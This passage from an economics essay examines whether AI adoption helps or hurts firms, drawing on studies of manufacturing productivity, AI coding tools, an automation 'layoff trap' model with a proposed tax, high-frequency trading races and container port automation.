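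But something else could explain the gap. The shares of plants that gave each answer add up to 100 percent, which suggests each manager named one main obstacle. Of those who didn't name expertise, most named cost or said they had no use for AI. A plant that can't afford AI may well be less productive than one that lacks only the experts, whether or not either uses it. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in two groups where the answer didn't predict AI use: workshops that make goods to order and firms with a single plant. In those groups the answer didn't clearly predict productivity either. That is reassuring, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of 6 percent. A loss of 1 or 2 percent seems a much safer conclusion than one of 44.

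### Which manufacturers recovered

Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew a little faster over those four years. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with an extra 0.8 percent growth in employment, 0.5 percent in sales and 0.3 percent in sales per worker. These figures exclude firms that closed before 2021, and McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the figures probably also contain some selection effect.

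The later productivity gain of 0.3 percent looks smaller than the earlier loss of about 2 percent. The two estimates measure productivity differently, so they can't be added up, but they don't suggest that the average adopter had made up its losses by 2021. The initial fall in the J-curve is therefore better established than the later rise.

The effect of AI on productivity depended heavily on a firm's age. McElheran and colleagues estimated that, from 2012 to 2017, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised productivity by about 3 percent at a five-year-old firm, but lowered it by 2 percent at a 25-year-old firm and by 4 percent at a 50-year-old one. The effect turned negative at an age of about 13. However, the data include only firms that existed in both 2012 and 2017, and young firms often fail. If AI caused some of those failures, the estimates leave out the losses.

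When factories more than 25 years old brought in AI, employees on the factory floor became less likely to review performance figures or to know the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that the decline of such routines could explain about half of the productivity loss at these plants. Toyota relied on this kind of shop-floor knowledge at Fremont. Factories with more AI also held more half-finished goods, perhaps to protect against breakdowns in an unfamiliar process.

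Firms that were trying to enter new markets lost less than others, but trying to grow by cutting costs didn't reduce losses. A manufacturer that uses AI only to make its existing products more cheaply may therefore be the most likely to lose from it, at least in the first few years.

An established manufacturer that put off AI until 2021 may therefore have avoided a loss. The main threat to it was a younger company with no old routines to disrupt, much as new steam mills threatened water mills more than converted mills did. But McElheran and colleagues didn't measure what happened to manufacturers whose rivals used AI, so we don't know whether young adopters took customers from them.

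### Are firms without AI losing ground?

The US Census Bureau estimated that only 22 percent of American firms used AI at the end of July 2026. A typical firm without AI therefore competes mostly with other firms that don't use it, although AI users tend to be larger and so account for more than 22 percent of business.

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the question asked and the firms surveyed. In McElheran and colleagues' 2021 survey, 22.8 percent of manufacturing plants used AI in some form, but only 12.6 percent did under a narrower definition. For Italy, Cullen and colleagues report that 27 percent of firms with at least 20 employees used AI in 2025, while the share is 8.2 percent in a European Union survey that includes firms with as few as 10 employees.

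Use is more common among the largest companies. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40 percent of the largest firms said they were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Only 37 percent of all respondents reported that AI had any effect on earnings, close to the previous year's share. These are managers' opinions, collected by a consultancy that sells advice on AI, and a manager who approved an expensive AI project has some incentive to believe it worked.

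Even if the 37 percent is roughly right, AI may still be useful to the other firms. They may be in the early part of the J-curve. Or competition may have forced them to pass the savings from AI on to customers, as on the technology treadmill in farming. In that case, a firm without AI would be in trouble even though its rivals were earning no more than before. Figures on adopters' profits can't distinguish this from AI having done very little.

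### More code, but not more customers

Software is the best place to look for AI's effects on output, because programmers took up AI early and many work in public. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

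With all the available tools, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes), but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases (finished versions that users can install). Some of the increase may have happened because people try new tools when they are busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, also made 23 percent more commits. Busy periods therefore don't explain most of the increase in commits, but they are a reason for some caution about the much smaller increase in releases.

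Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still have to do at each stage. Someone must check the new code, combine it with the rest and decide when it is ready. In their model, extra code is of little use without extra human effort at the next stage. With the values that fit their data best, the formula for one stage is

y = (0.75 / x³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where x is how many times more work arrives from the stage before, y is how many times more gets through, and human effort stays the same. If x is 1, so is y. If x grows without limit, y never exceeds 1.59. An infinite supply of code would thus raise the output of the next stage by at most 59 percent.

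The table compares this formula with what Demirer and colleagues measured for autocomplete, the earliest tool, which suggests code as the programmer types. The last column shows the measured gains from the newer agents that write and edit code alongside the programmer.

| Stage of work | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, by the formula | Coding agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | starting point | +741% |
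| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Changes submitted for review | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

Even if autocomplete produced unlimited code, releases would rise by only about 9 percent under the formula. Agents raise releases more because they also help with some later stages. If future tools take over more of the checking, releases could catch up with the amount of code.

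The rise in app releases has not yet brought more users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps received about as many ratings in their first three months as those from earlier months had (ratings are a proxy for downloads, which the Apple data don't include). The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. New apps for Android phones didn't attract more downloads either, and those for the Chrome browser attracted fewer.

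If twice as many new apps attract the same total number of users, each gets half as many on average. A developer who uses AI to publish three budgeting apps instead of one may just divide the same thousand users among them, in which case a rival without AI loses no users. Customers have limited time and money, and they can't switch to a product they never find. Some of the new apps may also not be good enough to draw people away from what they already use.

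But flat downloads don't prove that developers without AI are safe. A company can use AI to make the same app with fewer programmers, charge less for it and take its rivals' customers without publishing more apps. App store data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, so they wouldn't show a bank using AI to improve its lending system and winning borrowers from another bank.

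AI may threaten rivals more when its output needs little further work. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Goldberg and Lam of an online marketplace for stock images, where generative AI greatly increased supply and crowded out existing sellers. Stock images can be sold as they are, and a buyer who wants a photo of a sunset can easily choose a different one. But some of the sellers who lost out may have been using AI themselves.

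To learn whether this happens more widely, researchers would have to compare firms without AI whose rivals use it with similar firms whose rivals don't, as the French study did for robots. Neither McElheran and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues did this. Studies of large listed companies don't settle the question either. McElheran and colleagues describe those studies' results as mixed, and the researchers inferred AI use from job advertisements, which may miss firms that buy an AI subscription.

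### Will AI spread faster than robots?

AI should spread faster than robots wherever firms can rent it. A factory has to buy a robot, install it and often rearrange the building around it, but a programmer can subscribe to a coding assistant and use it the same day. Low fixed costs also led to much faster adoption in Hornbeck and colleagues' simulations of American mills.

Programmers have adopted AI very quickly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and used it to estimate that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions (short blocks of code) in the United States. Other countries are catching up. Demirer and colleagues report that by early 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent released in early 2025, had signed more than 5 percent of all public commits on GitHub. In Italy, slightly more firms used AI than robots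 in 2025, although some had owned robots for decades and many were only trying AI out.

AI looks much more expensive in factories. In McElheran and colleagues' survey, 43 percent of plant managers named cost as something that had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and 28 percent said they had found no use for it. An inspection system needs cameras and many examples of good and faulty products before it is useful, and these cost about the same whether the plant makes a thousand items or a million. Using more AI also seems to have led plants to buy more robots, in which case it increased their need for capital. The survey took place before chatbots became common, and newer systems may be easier to set up, though they still need cameras to inspect welds.

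Fast adoption makes it more likely that a firm's rivals will have AI soon, but it also makes catching up easier. A furniture maker that regrets not buying a robot has to find the money and wait for installation. An accountant who has put off using AI can usually start next week, and will probably get a better version than early adopters first had.

Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that programmers who wait to adopt AI coding tools don't fall far behind in skill at using them. The gain in commits among the first users of Claude Code rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model. The model behind autocomplete didn't change in the months studied, and the gain among its first users did not grow with practice. If most of the benefit comes from the model, someone who starts a year late gets nearly all of it at once and has missed only the extra work they could have done that year.

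Firms may find it harder to catch up than individual programmers do. The young manufacturers that did well with AI had to fit their production around it, and a competitor can't buy that experience with a subscription. A late adopter's best customers may also have signed long contracts elsewhere. The harm from starting late therefore depends on how much of the benefit comes with the software and how much a firm has to work out for itself. That balance could differ a great deal between an accountant's office and a car factory.

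## Can a race to automate leave every firm worse off?

A race to automate could in theory leave every firm worse off, but nobody has yet shown that this has happened. When farmers on the technology treadmill compete their profits away, people who buy food gain much of what the farmers lose. Other races mostly waste resources. Two firms that each buy a machine too early, to get ahead of the other, pay too much for it, and traders who spend heavily to be a fraction of a second faster than each other may be wasting money in a similar way. A race to replace workers could cause a different harm, because workers are also customers. A company that lays off 100 people saves their wages, but those people then buy less, and most of the lost sales fall on other companies.

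Economists call this a demand externality, meaning a loss of sales that a firm causes for other firms and has no reason to take into account. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas modeled it in *The AI Layoff Trap*, first published in March 2026.

### The model

An industry has N identical firms. Each starts with the same number of tasks, all done by people, and chooses a share α of them to hand over to AI. Every automated task puts one worker out of a job. The other symbols are:

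- w, the wage for a task, and c, the cost of having AI do it, so that s = w − c is the saving
- k, which measures how quickly automation gets harder (the next task costs an extra kα to integrate)
- λ, the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's product
- η, the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits

Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)w from the industry's sales. The firms share those sales equally, so the one that automates loses only ℓ/N. It goes on automating until the saving on the next task no longer covers the integration cost and its own lost sales, that is, until s = kα + ℓ/N. This gives

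α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms instead chose a common rate to maximise their combined profit, they would have to count the whole loss:

α = (s − ℓ) / k

Both formulas apply as long as the result is between 0 and 1. The two rates differ by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms.

Suppose the wage is 1 per task, AI costs 0.3 per task and k is 1. Suppose also that workers spend half their income on the product and recover 30 percent of lost wages. Automating a task then saves a firm 0.7 but reduces the industry's sales by 0.35, and the firms as a group do best by automating 35 percent of tasks. The table shows the model's results for different numbers of firms.

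| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Rise in each firm's profit, as % of its original wage bill | Workers' income, as % of its original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% | 76% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | 2.2% | 56% |
| Very many | almost 70% | almost 0% | 51% |

A single firm chooses the automation rate that maximizes total profit because it bears the whole loss in sales from its layoffs. Five firms automate nearly twice as much and gain about a third as much profit from it. They are worse off than if they had all held back, but still better off than before AI. They would end up worse off than before AI only if they lost more sales per layoff. For example, if displaced workers recovered none of their wages, the five firms would automate 60 percent of tasks, and their profits would fall by 6 percent of the original wage bill.

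These numbers only illustrate the model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not estimate the gap for any real industry.

### Why no firm holds back

A firm can foresee all of this and still have no reason to stop automating. Its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whether it automates or not, so its best rate of automation is the same whatever they do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

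Suppose an industry has two firms and no integration costs, and each firm that fully automates saves 40 but reduces sales by 30 at both firms. If only one automates, it gains 10 and the other loses 30. If both do, each saves 40 but loses 60 in sales, leaving it 20 worse off than if neither had automated. Yet each firm is 10 better off automating, whatever the other does. A promise to hold back would not help unless someone could enforce it, because either firm would gain by breaking it.

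An agreement that leaves out some firms also falls short. If four of the five firms in the earlier example chose their rate together, they would automate 42 percent of tasks, because they would still ignore the damage to the fifth. The fifth would keep automating 63 percent.

Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, reads the model as a modern version of Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which competition compels companies to do things that make sense for each of them but undermine the economy they all depend on. This describes the outcome well, but in the basic model rivals don't force a firm to automate. It would automate 63 percent of its tasks even if its four rivals never used AI. So the model doesn't explain why Italian firms planned to use more robots after they learned how many of their competitors had them.

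Rivals' choices start to matter when AI gets more done than the person it replaces. Each firm then also has market share to gain by automating. But if all of them automate equally, their shares stay the same and the extra output only lowers the price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay where she is. It widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would maximize their joint profit.

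Cheaper AI does not change the gap between the best joint rate of automation and the rate firms choose. If AI's cost drops from 0.3 to 0.2, the best joint rate rises from 35 to 45 percent and the rate five firms choose rises from 63 to 73 percent, so the gap stays at 28 points. The Red Queen effect also does not mean that more productive AI makes society poorer overall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that their measure of welfare adds up incomes in money, so it leaves out the gain from each dollar buying more.

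### Taxing automation

A government could close the gap by charging each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. This charge, called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, would be ℓ(1 − 1/N) for each automated task. With five firms, that is 0.28, or 28 percent of the wage. The tax reduces a firm's saving per task from 0.7 to 0.42. The firm still loses 0.07 in sales of its own, so it stops automating at 35 percent of tasks.

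Whether firms would welcome the tax depends on where the money goes. In the example, each firm would pay 9.8 percent of its original wage bill, more than the 6.1 percent it gains from automating at the best joint rate. If the government kept the money, firms would be worse off than in the race. Refunding the same amount to every firm, regardless of how much it automates, would solve this. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it is more natural to spend the revenue on wage insurance or retraining for displaced workers. Firms would then get some of the money back through sales, and the tax could fall as more people found good jobs.

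Most other remedies fail in the model because they do not change what a firm gains or loses by automating one more task. If a profit tax leaves a firm with 80 percent of its profit, the automation rate that maximises its profit before tax also maximises its profit after tax. A universal basic income goes to everyone, so it raises a firm's sales by the same amount however many people the firm lays off. If the income makes the industry more profitable, it may attract new firms, which would widen the gap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not rule out every form of basic income, since payments that go only to displaced workers would narrow the gap.

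Giving workers a share of profits also helps a little, because they spend part of it on the industry's product. But even if five firms handed over all their profits, they would automate 58 percent of tasks instead of 63. No firm would volunteer to share profits, since most of the extra sales would go to its rivals.

The March version of the paper says that only an automation tax can correct the problem. That was a little too strong even within the model, since the problem would also disappear if displaced workers recovered their full wages. The abstract that Ganz quotes in August says only that such a tax "can" correct it.

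Several commentators have taken up the tax. Tax Research UK's *AI automation will not be our salvation* (2026) concludes that governments can't leave the pace of automation to private companies alone. Santens's *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax That Gets Us There* (2026) disagrees with the result on basic income but supports the tax. Santens would let companies avoid it by sharing the gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. In the model, the four-day week would work because workers on full pay would keep spending, but lower prices would not replace lost income.

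### Does the spending really disappear?

The spending that a layoff removes from one industry may reappear elsewhere. AI with Mike's blog review *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand* lists the assumptions that rule this out: a single closed industry, identical firms, and owners who spend none of their profits on the industry's product.

The example also assumes that workers spend half their income on what their own industry makes. Furniture workers spend nowhere near that share on furniture. If the share is 2 percent, the gap for five firms shrinks from 28 percentage points to about one. A share of one half makes sense only if the "industry" is a large part of the whole economy. But then the industry also makes the holidays, houses and cars that owners buy, and it is much harder to justify leaving out the owners' spending.

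Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption. If owners spend half their profits in the industry, five firms automate 58 percent of tasks instead of 63, so most of the gap remains. They also argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because people who lose their jobs buy less from every industry. That is true, but the owners of a more profitable firm may also buy more from every industry, or invest in new buildings and equipment. The model also assumes that none of the money firms pay for AI returns to the industry as spending, although that money pays engineers, builders and power companies, whose employees buy things too.

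There is some evidence that savings from automation raise demand elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each robot in the United States eliminated fewer jobs nationally than locally, so gains elsewhere offset only part of the local loss.

Lower prices are a further complication, because the basic model counts lost wages and profits as a loss but leaves out what some buyers gain. In the model, an automated industry makes exactly as many goods as before, and the price falls until buyers take them all. Suppose the product first sells for 1.2. When five firms automate, laid-off workers spend less and the price drops to 0.98. A pensioner whose income has not changed can then buy it for 18 percent less. So even the race in this model partly moves money from producers to buyers, as the treadmill does.

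Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that falling wages, by making people cheaper relative to AI, would narrow the gap but not close it. If wages fell nearly to the cost of AI, firms would stop automating, but workers would have little more to spend than if they had lost their jobs.

New firms don't fix the problem either, since each one bears only a fraction of the sales losses its automation causes. In one version of the model without integration costs, though, entry stops at the largest number of firms at which none automates, because one more would set off full automation and wipe out the profit that attracted it.

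A tax based on wrong assumptions about lost spending can do as much damage as the race. Suppose officials believe that displaced workers recover 30 percent of their wages and set the tax at 0.28, but the workers in fact recover all of them. The best joint automation rate is then 70 percent, but the tax holds five firms to 42 percent. That is 28 points too low. In the original example the race pushed the rate 28 points too high, and in the model the two errors cause equal losses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right that a rough tax can still help, but only if officials' estimate of the lost spending is close to correct.

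The authorities would also have to find out how much each firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records. This could work for a company that replaces its call centre, but the records of a start-up that never employed anyone to answer the phone would show no lost jobs. Companies might move the work abroad, so a tax in one country might need similar taxes elsewhere or a charge at the border.

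### Will new jobs replace the lost spending?

Economists have traditionally been less worried about lost demand because automation has tended to create new tasks for people, as spinning machines did for handloom weavers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. In the layoff model, it is part of η, the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover. If that share rises from 30 to 70 percent, the gap between the share of tasks five firms automate and the share that would be best shrinks from 28 percentage points to 12. If displaced workers find jobs that pay 20 percent more than their old ones, the five firms automate too little, 72 percent of tasks when 80 percent would be best, because most of the extra spending goes to each firm's rivals.

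Past experience suggests that many displaced workers do not recover their wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, which found large and lasting losses of earnings, and work by David Autor and co-authors (2024), which finds that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new kinds of work have not always kept up. But the share that matters here is the one for people replaced by AI, and it will depend on how quickly they lose their jobs, since a million people who could find new work over ten years may not be able to if they all need it within one.

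Firms may also automate too slowly. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) considers a company that needs its workers to teach an AI system their jobs. Workers who expect to lose their jobs once the training is complete have less to fear from being fired for slacking, so the company has to pay them more to keep working hard. If it can offer only wages, it may train AI more slowly and adopt it less often than would be efficient. The company can avoid the delay by promising a bonus when the training is finished, provided workers trust it to pay. Gans and Landry's example is Meta, which began recording employees' keystrokes and mouse movements as training data in April 2026. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and by June the company had scaled it back.

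Their model leaves out lost customers, and the layoff model leaves out uncooperative workers, so both could apply to the same company. Whether that company automates too much or too little would depend on which effect was larger, and nobody has measured either.

Forecasts of AI unemployment don't measure how much firms destroy each other's sales by automating. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, a paper on the San Francisco Federal Reserve's website, describes one possible future in which productivity more than triples and employment falls by 23 percent. That result comes from a model of how workers and employers find each other, not from lost sales. In another outcome of the same model, AI grows without limit and has little effect on employment.

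### What would show up in the data

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits in industries that are laying off many people because of AI. They argue that under ordinary competition, a technology that cuts costs should raise profits. But on the farming treadmill, machines that cut costs leave profits no higher in the end. A recession also causes both layoffs and lower profits.

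Better evidence would come from tracking consumer spending. Suppose a large employer in one town replaces a thousand people with AI, while a similar employer in another town does not. If shops and restaurants in the first town then lose sales, that would be a sign of the demand externality. To show that the spending had disappeared rather than moved, researchers would also have to check whether it had risen where the employer's shareholders and suppliers live. They would also need to separate lost spending from business stealing. The losses of Spanish manufacturers without robots, for instance, seem to reflect customers switching suppliers more than a fall in demand for the industry's products.

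Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas name customer support, software services and the back offices of banks as good places to start. They acknowledge that the effect would require faster and larger displacement than has happened so far. One of their examples is Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would soon do the same. Sahm (2026) replied to him in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* that Block is not typical of the tens of millions of American businesses.

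So far the losses seem to fall mainly on people at the start of their careers. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports on studies that find firms are hiring fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI. In customer service, employment of older workers has stayed fairly stable or grown. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, says AI has displaced relatively few people, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*.

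Barr also reported that workers' share of American national income fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If owners spend less of their income than workers do, this shift could weaken demand. But the decline began in 2001, long before companies could replace staff with AI agents, and Barr attributes part of it to measurement problems.

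## Has competition put machines in charge of essential systems?

Competition can push a service towards automation only if companies compete to provide it, and many essential systems have a single provider. A car maker that ignores a cheaper process may lose its buyers, but a water company that does the same keeps its customers because they have no other supplier. It loses money only if the regulator won't let it charge for the extra cost.

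A monopoly may still want to automate, since it keeps what it saves on labour until the regulator cuts its prices. Regulation can even favour machines over people. For example, a regulator might let an electricity company recover exactly what it spends on wages but earn 8 percent a year on equipment. If the company borrows at 5 percent to buy $10 million of automatic switches, its owners make $300,000 a year, whereas they would make nothing by paying staff to do the same work.

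Machines can also be "in charge" to different degrees. Some software only advises, as when a program recommends which power stations to run and an engineer decides. Other machines, such as automatic cranes and milking robots, act on their own while a person watches and can stop them. A few act too fast for anyone to step in before the damage is done. The important difference is whether a person can notice a mistake and stop it in time. A crane that puts a container in the wrong row wastes a few minutes, but a trading program can send thousands of bad orders before anyone notices.

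### The race for speed in financial markets

Financial markets are the clearest case of competition leading firms to hand work to machines that people can't supervise as it happens. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. By the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most exchanges. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. High-frequency firms do this with computers that post and cancel offers in millionths of a second.

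Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the way exchanges process orders. For example, a market maker may be offering to sell a share for £10.01 when share prices jump in Chicago and the share becomes worth £10.03. Every trading firm sees the news at the same moment. The market maker tries to cancel the old offer, and the others try to buy at £10.01 before it can. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the first to arrive wins, even if only by a microsecond. Traders call buying at an out-of-date price "sniping", and economists call it latency arbitrage.

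Competition doesn't shrink this profit the way it shrinks easy profits in most markets, because one firm still arrives first however fast they all become. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the 2015 paper, describes the opportunities as looking like a constant. Firms have therefore kept spending on microwave links, undersea cables, equipment on the roofs of exchanges and, more recently, satellites. A market maker that stays out of the race loses money each time a faster firm snipes it.

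### Measuring a race that lasts microseconds

For years nobody could say how much these races cost, because exchanges' ordinary records show only the winners. A firm that tries to buy an old offer and arrives too late leaves no trace in them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used data that included the failures. The British financial regulator obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies' shares, some 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when the messages met four conditions:

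1. At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
2. Either at least two of them tried to take the offer, or one tried to take it and another tried to cancel it.
3. At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
4. The messages arrived so close together that the second sender can't have been reacting to the first.

To apply the last condition, they worked out how soon a reaction was possible. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest traders needed another 29 to respond. A second message that arrived within about 179 microseconds of the first must therefore have been a response to something else, presumably the same news. (They adjusted the limit to the exchange's actual speed each time, up to a maximum of 500 microseconds.)

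The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The first winner typically beat the first loser by 46 microseconds, and most often by 5 to 10. People need roughly a fifth of a second to react, which is more than 4,000 times as long as the typical gap. In about 4 percent of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. All the races in a share added up to 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22 percent of its trading by value.

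The average race is worth about £2, and about a fifth of races are unprofitable one second later. Together, races cost investors about 50p on a £10,000 trade. The spread on such a trade was just over £3, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would make trading about 17 percent cheaper. They estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. The worldwide figure is a lot to infer from nine weeks on one exchange, though the link between races and trading volume was steady throughout those weeks.

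These costs come from the race for speed, not from electronic trading itself. Replacing people with computers made trading considerably cheaper for investors, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms still measured their speed in thousandths of a second or more. Since then, investors have been paying for firms' competition to make the same trades slightly sooner.

More recent evidence is harder to interpret. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of Chicago's CME futures exchange, also examines transactions only a few microseconds apart. But the exchange's public data leave out failed orders, so they can't show whether firms were racing for the same offer, whether they were reacting to each other's trades, or whether the exchange's equipment just bunched their orders together.

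### What happened to the slower traders?

The fastest firms win most races, but they haven't driven everyone else out. Six firms won 82 percent of the London races and also lost 87 percent of them, because they were mostly racing each other. Participants outside the top six still supplied 58 percent of the offers that racers took.

A slow trader can survive because the spread widens enough to cover its losses, as Aquilina and colleagues show by extending the model of Budish and colleagues. In an invented example, five fast firms watch a share. Whoever makes the market in it earns £100 a day from ordinary investors, but loses £100 a day if rivals always trade on its out-of-date offers before it cancels them. A slow market maker never cancels in time, so it breaks even. A fast one cancels first one time in five, so it loses £80 and keeps £20. A fast firm could also make £20 by sniping a slow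 market maker's out-of-date offers and winning one race in five. Some fast firms may therefore prefer to snipe and leave the market making to others.

The London data fit this account. Market makers lost money on trades in races and made a modest profit on their other trades, whether or not they were among the fastest firms. So competition has made it impossible to win races by hand or with last year's computers, but a slow firm can still do business as long as investors pay a wider spread.

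### Three ways to limit the machines

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive in each interval and match them at a single price. A firm that is 50 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only from news that arrived in the last 50 microseconds before an auction, which is one two-thousandth of the interval. If the news came earlier, the market maker could cancel its old offer in time, or several firms would bid for the same shares and the highest bid would win.

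Batch auctions would end the race for speed without putting people back in control, because a tenth of a second is still too short for a human trader to react. But the auctions might make markets more stable. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that market makers who fear sniping less would offer to trade larger amounts, making sudden small crashes less likely. They also pointed out that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast. A backlog of messages in the trading systems seems to have contributed to the lurch in US government bond prices on 15 October 2014.

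A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to some or all orders. If buyers' orders have to wait and cancellations don't, the market maker gets a head start. The American exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds, and exchanges in Chicago and London have proposed their own delays. However, exchanges may not want to end the race, because they profit from selling fast traders space near their computers and quick access to data. *Liquid Speed* (2019) reports a warning by Brolley and Cimon that an exchange may choose the speed bump design that earns it the most money.

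Circuit breakers come closest to returning control to people. In the United States, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 share index during the day stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it again, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. These halts give people time to find out what is happening and correct or withdraw a faulty program. But prices have to fall a long way first, so circuit breakers limit the damage but don't let anyone approve the trades that cause it.

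Trading firms that wanted to win races had to automate. But they needed microsecond speeds only because exchanges serve whoever arrives first, a rule that exchanges or their regulators could change.

### Do ports that keep their crane drivers lose cargo?

Ports compete too, since a shipping line can often unload in a different harbour, but most have automated far less than stock exchanges. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* counts 76 container terminals with some automated operations, or 9 percent of the world's main terminals. They take up 14.7 percent of the total terminal area because they tend to be large. The first one opened in Rotterdam in 1993, and in the more than thirty years since, competition has not forced most terminals to automate.

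Conventional ports don't seem to have had much competitive reason to automate. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. Hansa's *case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021), a shipping magazine's summary, reports that a port's size, location and organisation matter more than automation. ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals* describes a review of recent research and industry data that found lower productivity at automated terminals but predicted that better technology would change that.

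A survey of port operators by the consultancy McKinsey found a similar gap between hopes and results. According to *The future of automated ports*, the operators expected automation to cut operating costs by 25 to 55 percent and raise productivity by 10 to 35 percent. Costs fell by 15 to 35 percent, but productivity also fell, by 7 to 15 percent. One executive said that cranes at fully automated terminals made a little over 20 moves an hour, compared with almost 40 at many conventional ones. For a ship that needs 3,000 moves, four cranes would take 34 hours at 22 moves an hour each, but only 20 hours at 37. Few terminals can differ by that much if the survey's averages are right, but a shipping line would notice even a 10 percent delay.

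This evidence has weaknesses. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found too little research to draw broad conclusions and relied on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators, unions and other organisations. Two terminal operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Another said automation had doubled its capacity and helped make its terminal the most productive in the country, though the new machines broke down more often. A selection effect is also possible, but automated terminals are larger, which should help their results, so their failure to do better on average is more striking.

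Ports seem to have had more success automating tasks such as checking trucks in than moving containers. All of the ten largest American container ports have at least one terminal that uses software for such tasks, and most of the people GAO interviewed said this technology improved performance. Only four of the ten have automated equipment for moving containers. Sensors can fail in rain or fog that a driver could still see through, and machines can't deal with a misplaced container. One operator went back to its old cranes after finding remote-controlled ones slower.

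### Why ports automate anyway

The cost of the equipment favours big terminals with steady traffic. Some American ports and operators told GAO that automated cargo equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would be near the end of its working life. One organisation estimated that a terminal must handle at least 2.5 to 3 million standard containers a year to have a chance of earning its money back. Most American ports handle less than that. Rebuilding an existing terminal also interrupts its business, a switching cost like the one the water mills faced, so two operators said it was easier to automate on new land.

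Ports with steady traffic usually have customers who can't easily leave. According to Hansa's summary, automation suits gateway ports, which serve the surrounding region and can count on much of its cargo. It is less suited to ports that mainly transfer containers between ships, because shipping lines can move that business elsewhere and traffic there varies more. If so, the ports under the most competitive pressure have the least reason to automate. Some of the people GAO interviewed said the opposite, that transferring containers from ship to ship is simpler and therefore easier to automate. Singapore gave that as a key reason for its decision to automate. Both could be true, since a very large transfer port may have enough traffic to keep its machines busy even in a bad month.

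Many terminals have reasons to automate other than winning ships from rivals. Some had run out of space and wanted machines that could stack containers more tightly. California requires ports to cut their emissions, and several operators replaced diesel vehicles with electric ones that were also automated. One operator said its terminal had two or three injuries a month before its automated cranes arrived and none in the months since. In parts of Europe, ports can't find enough workers.

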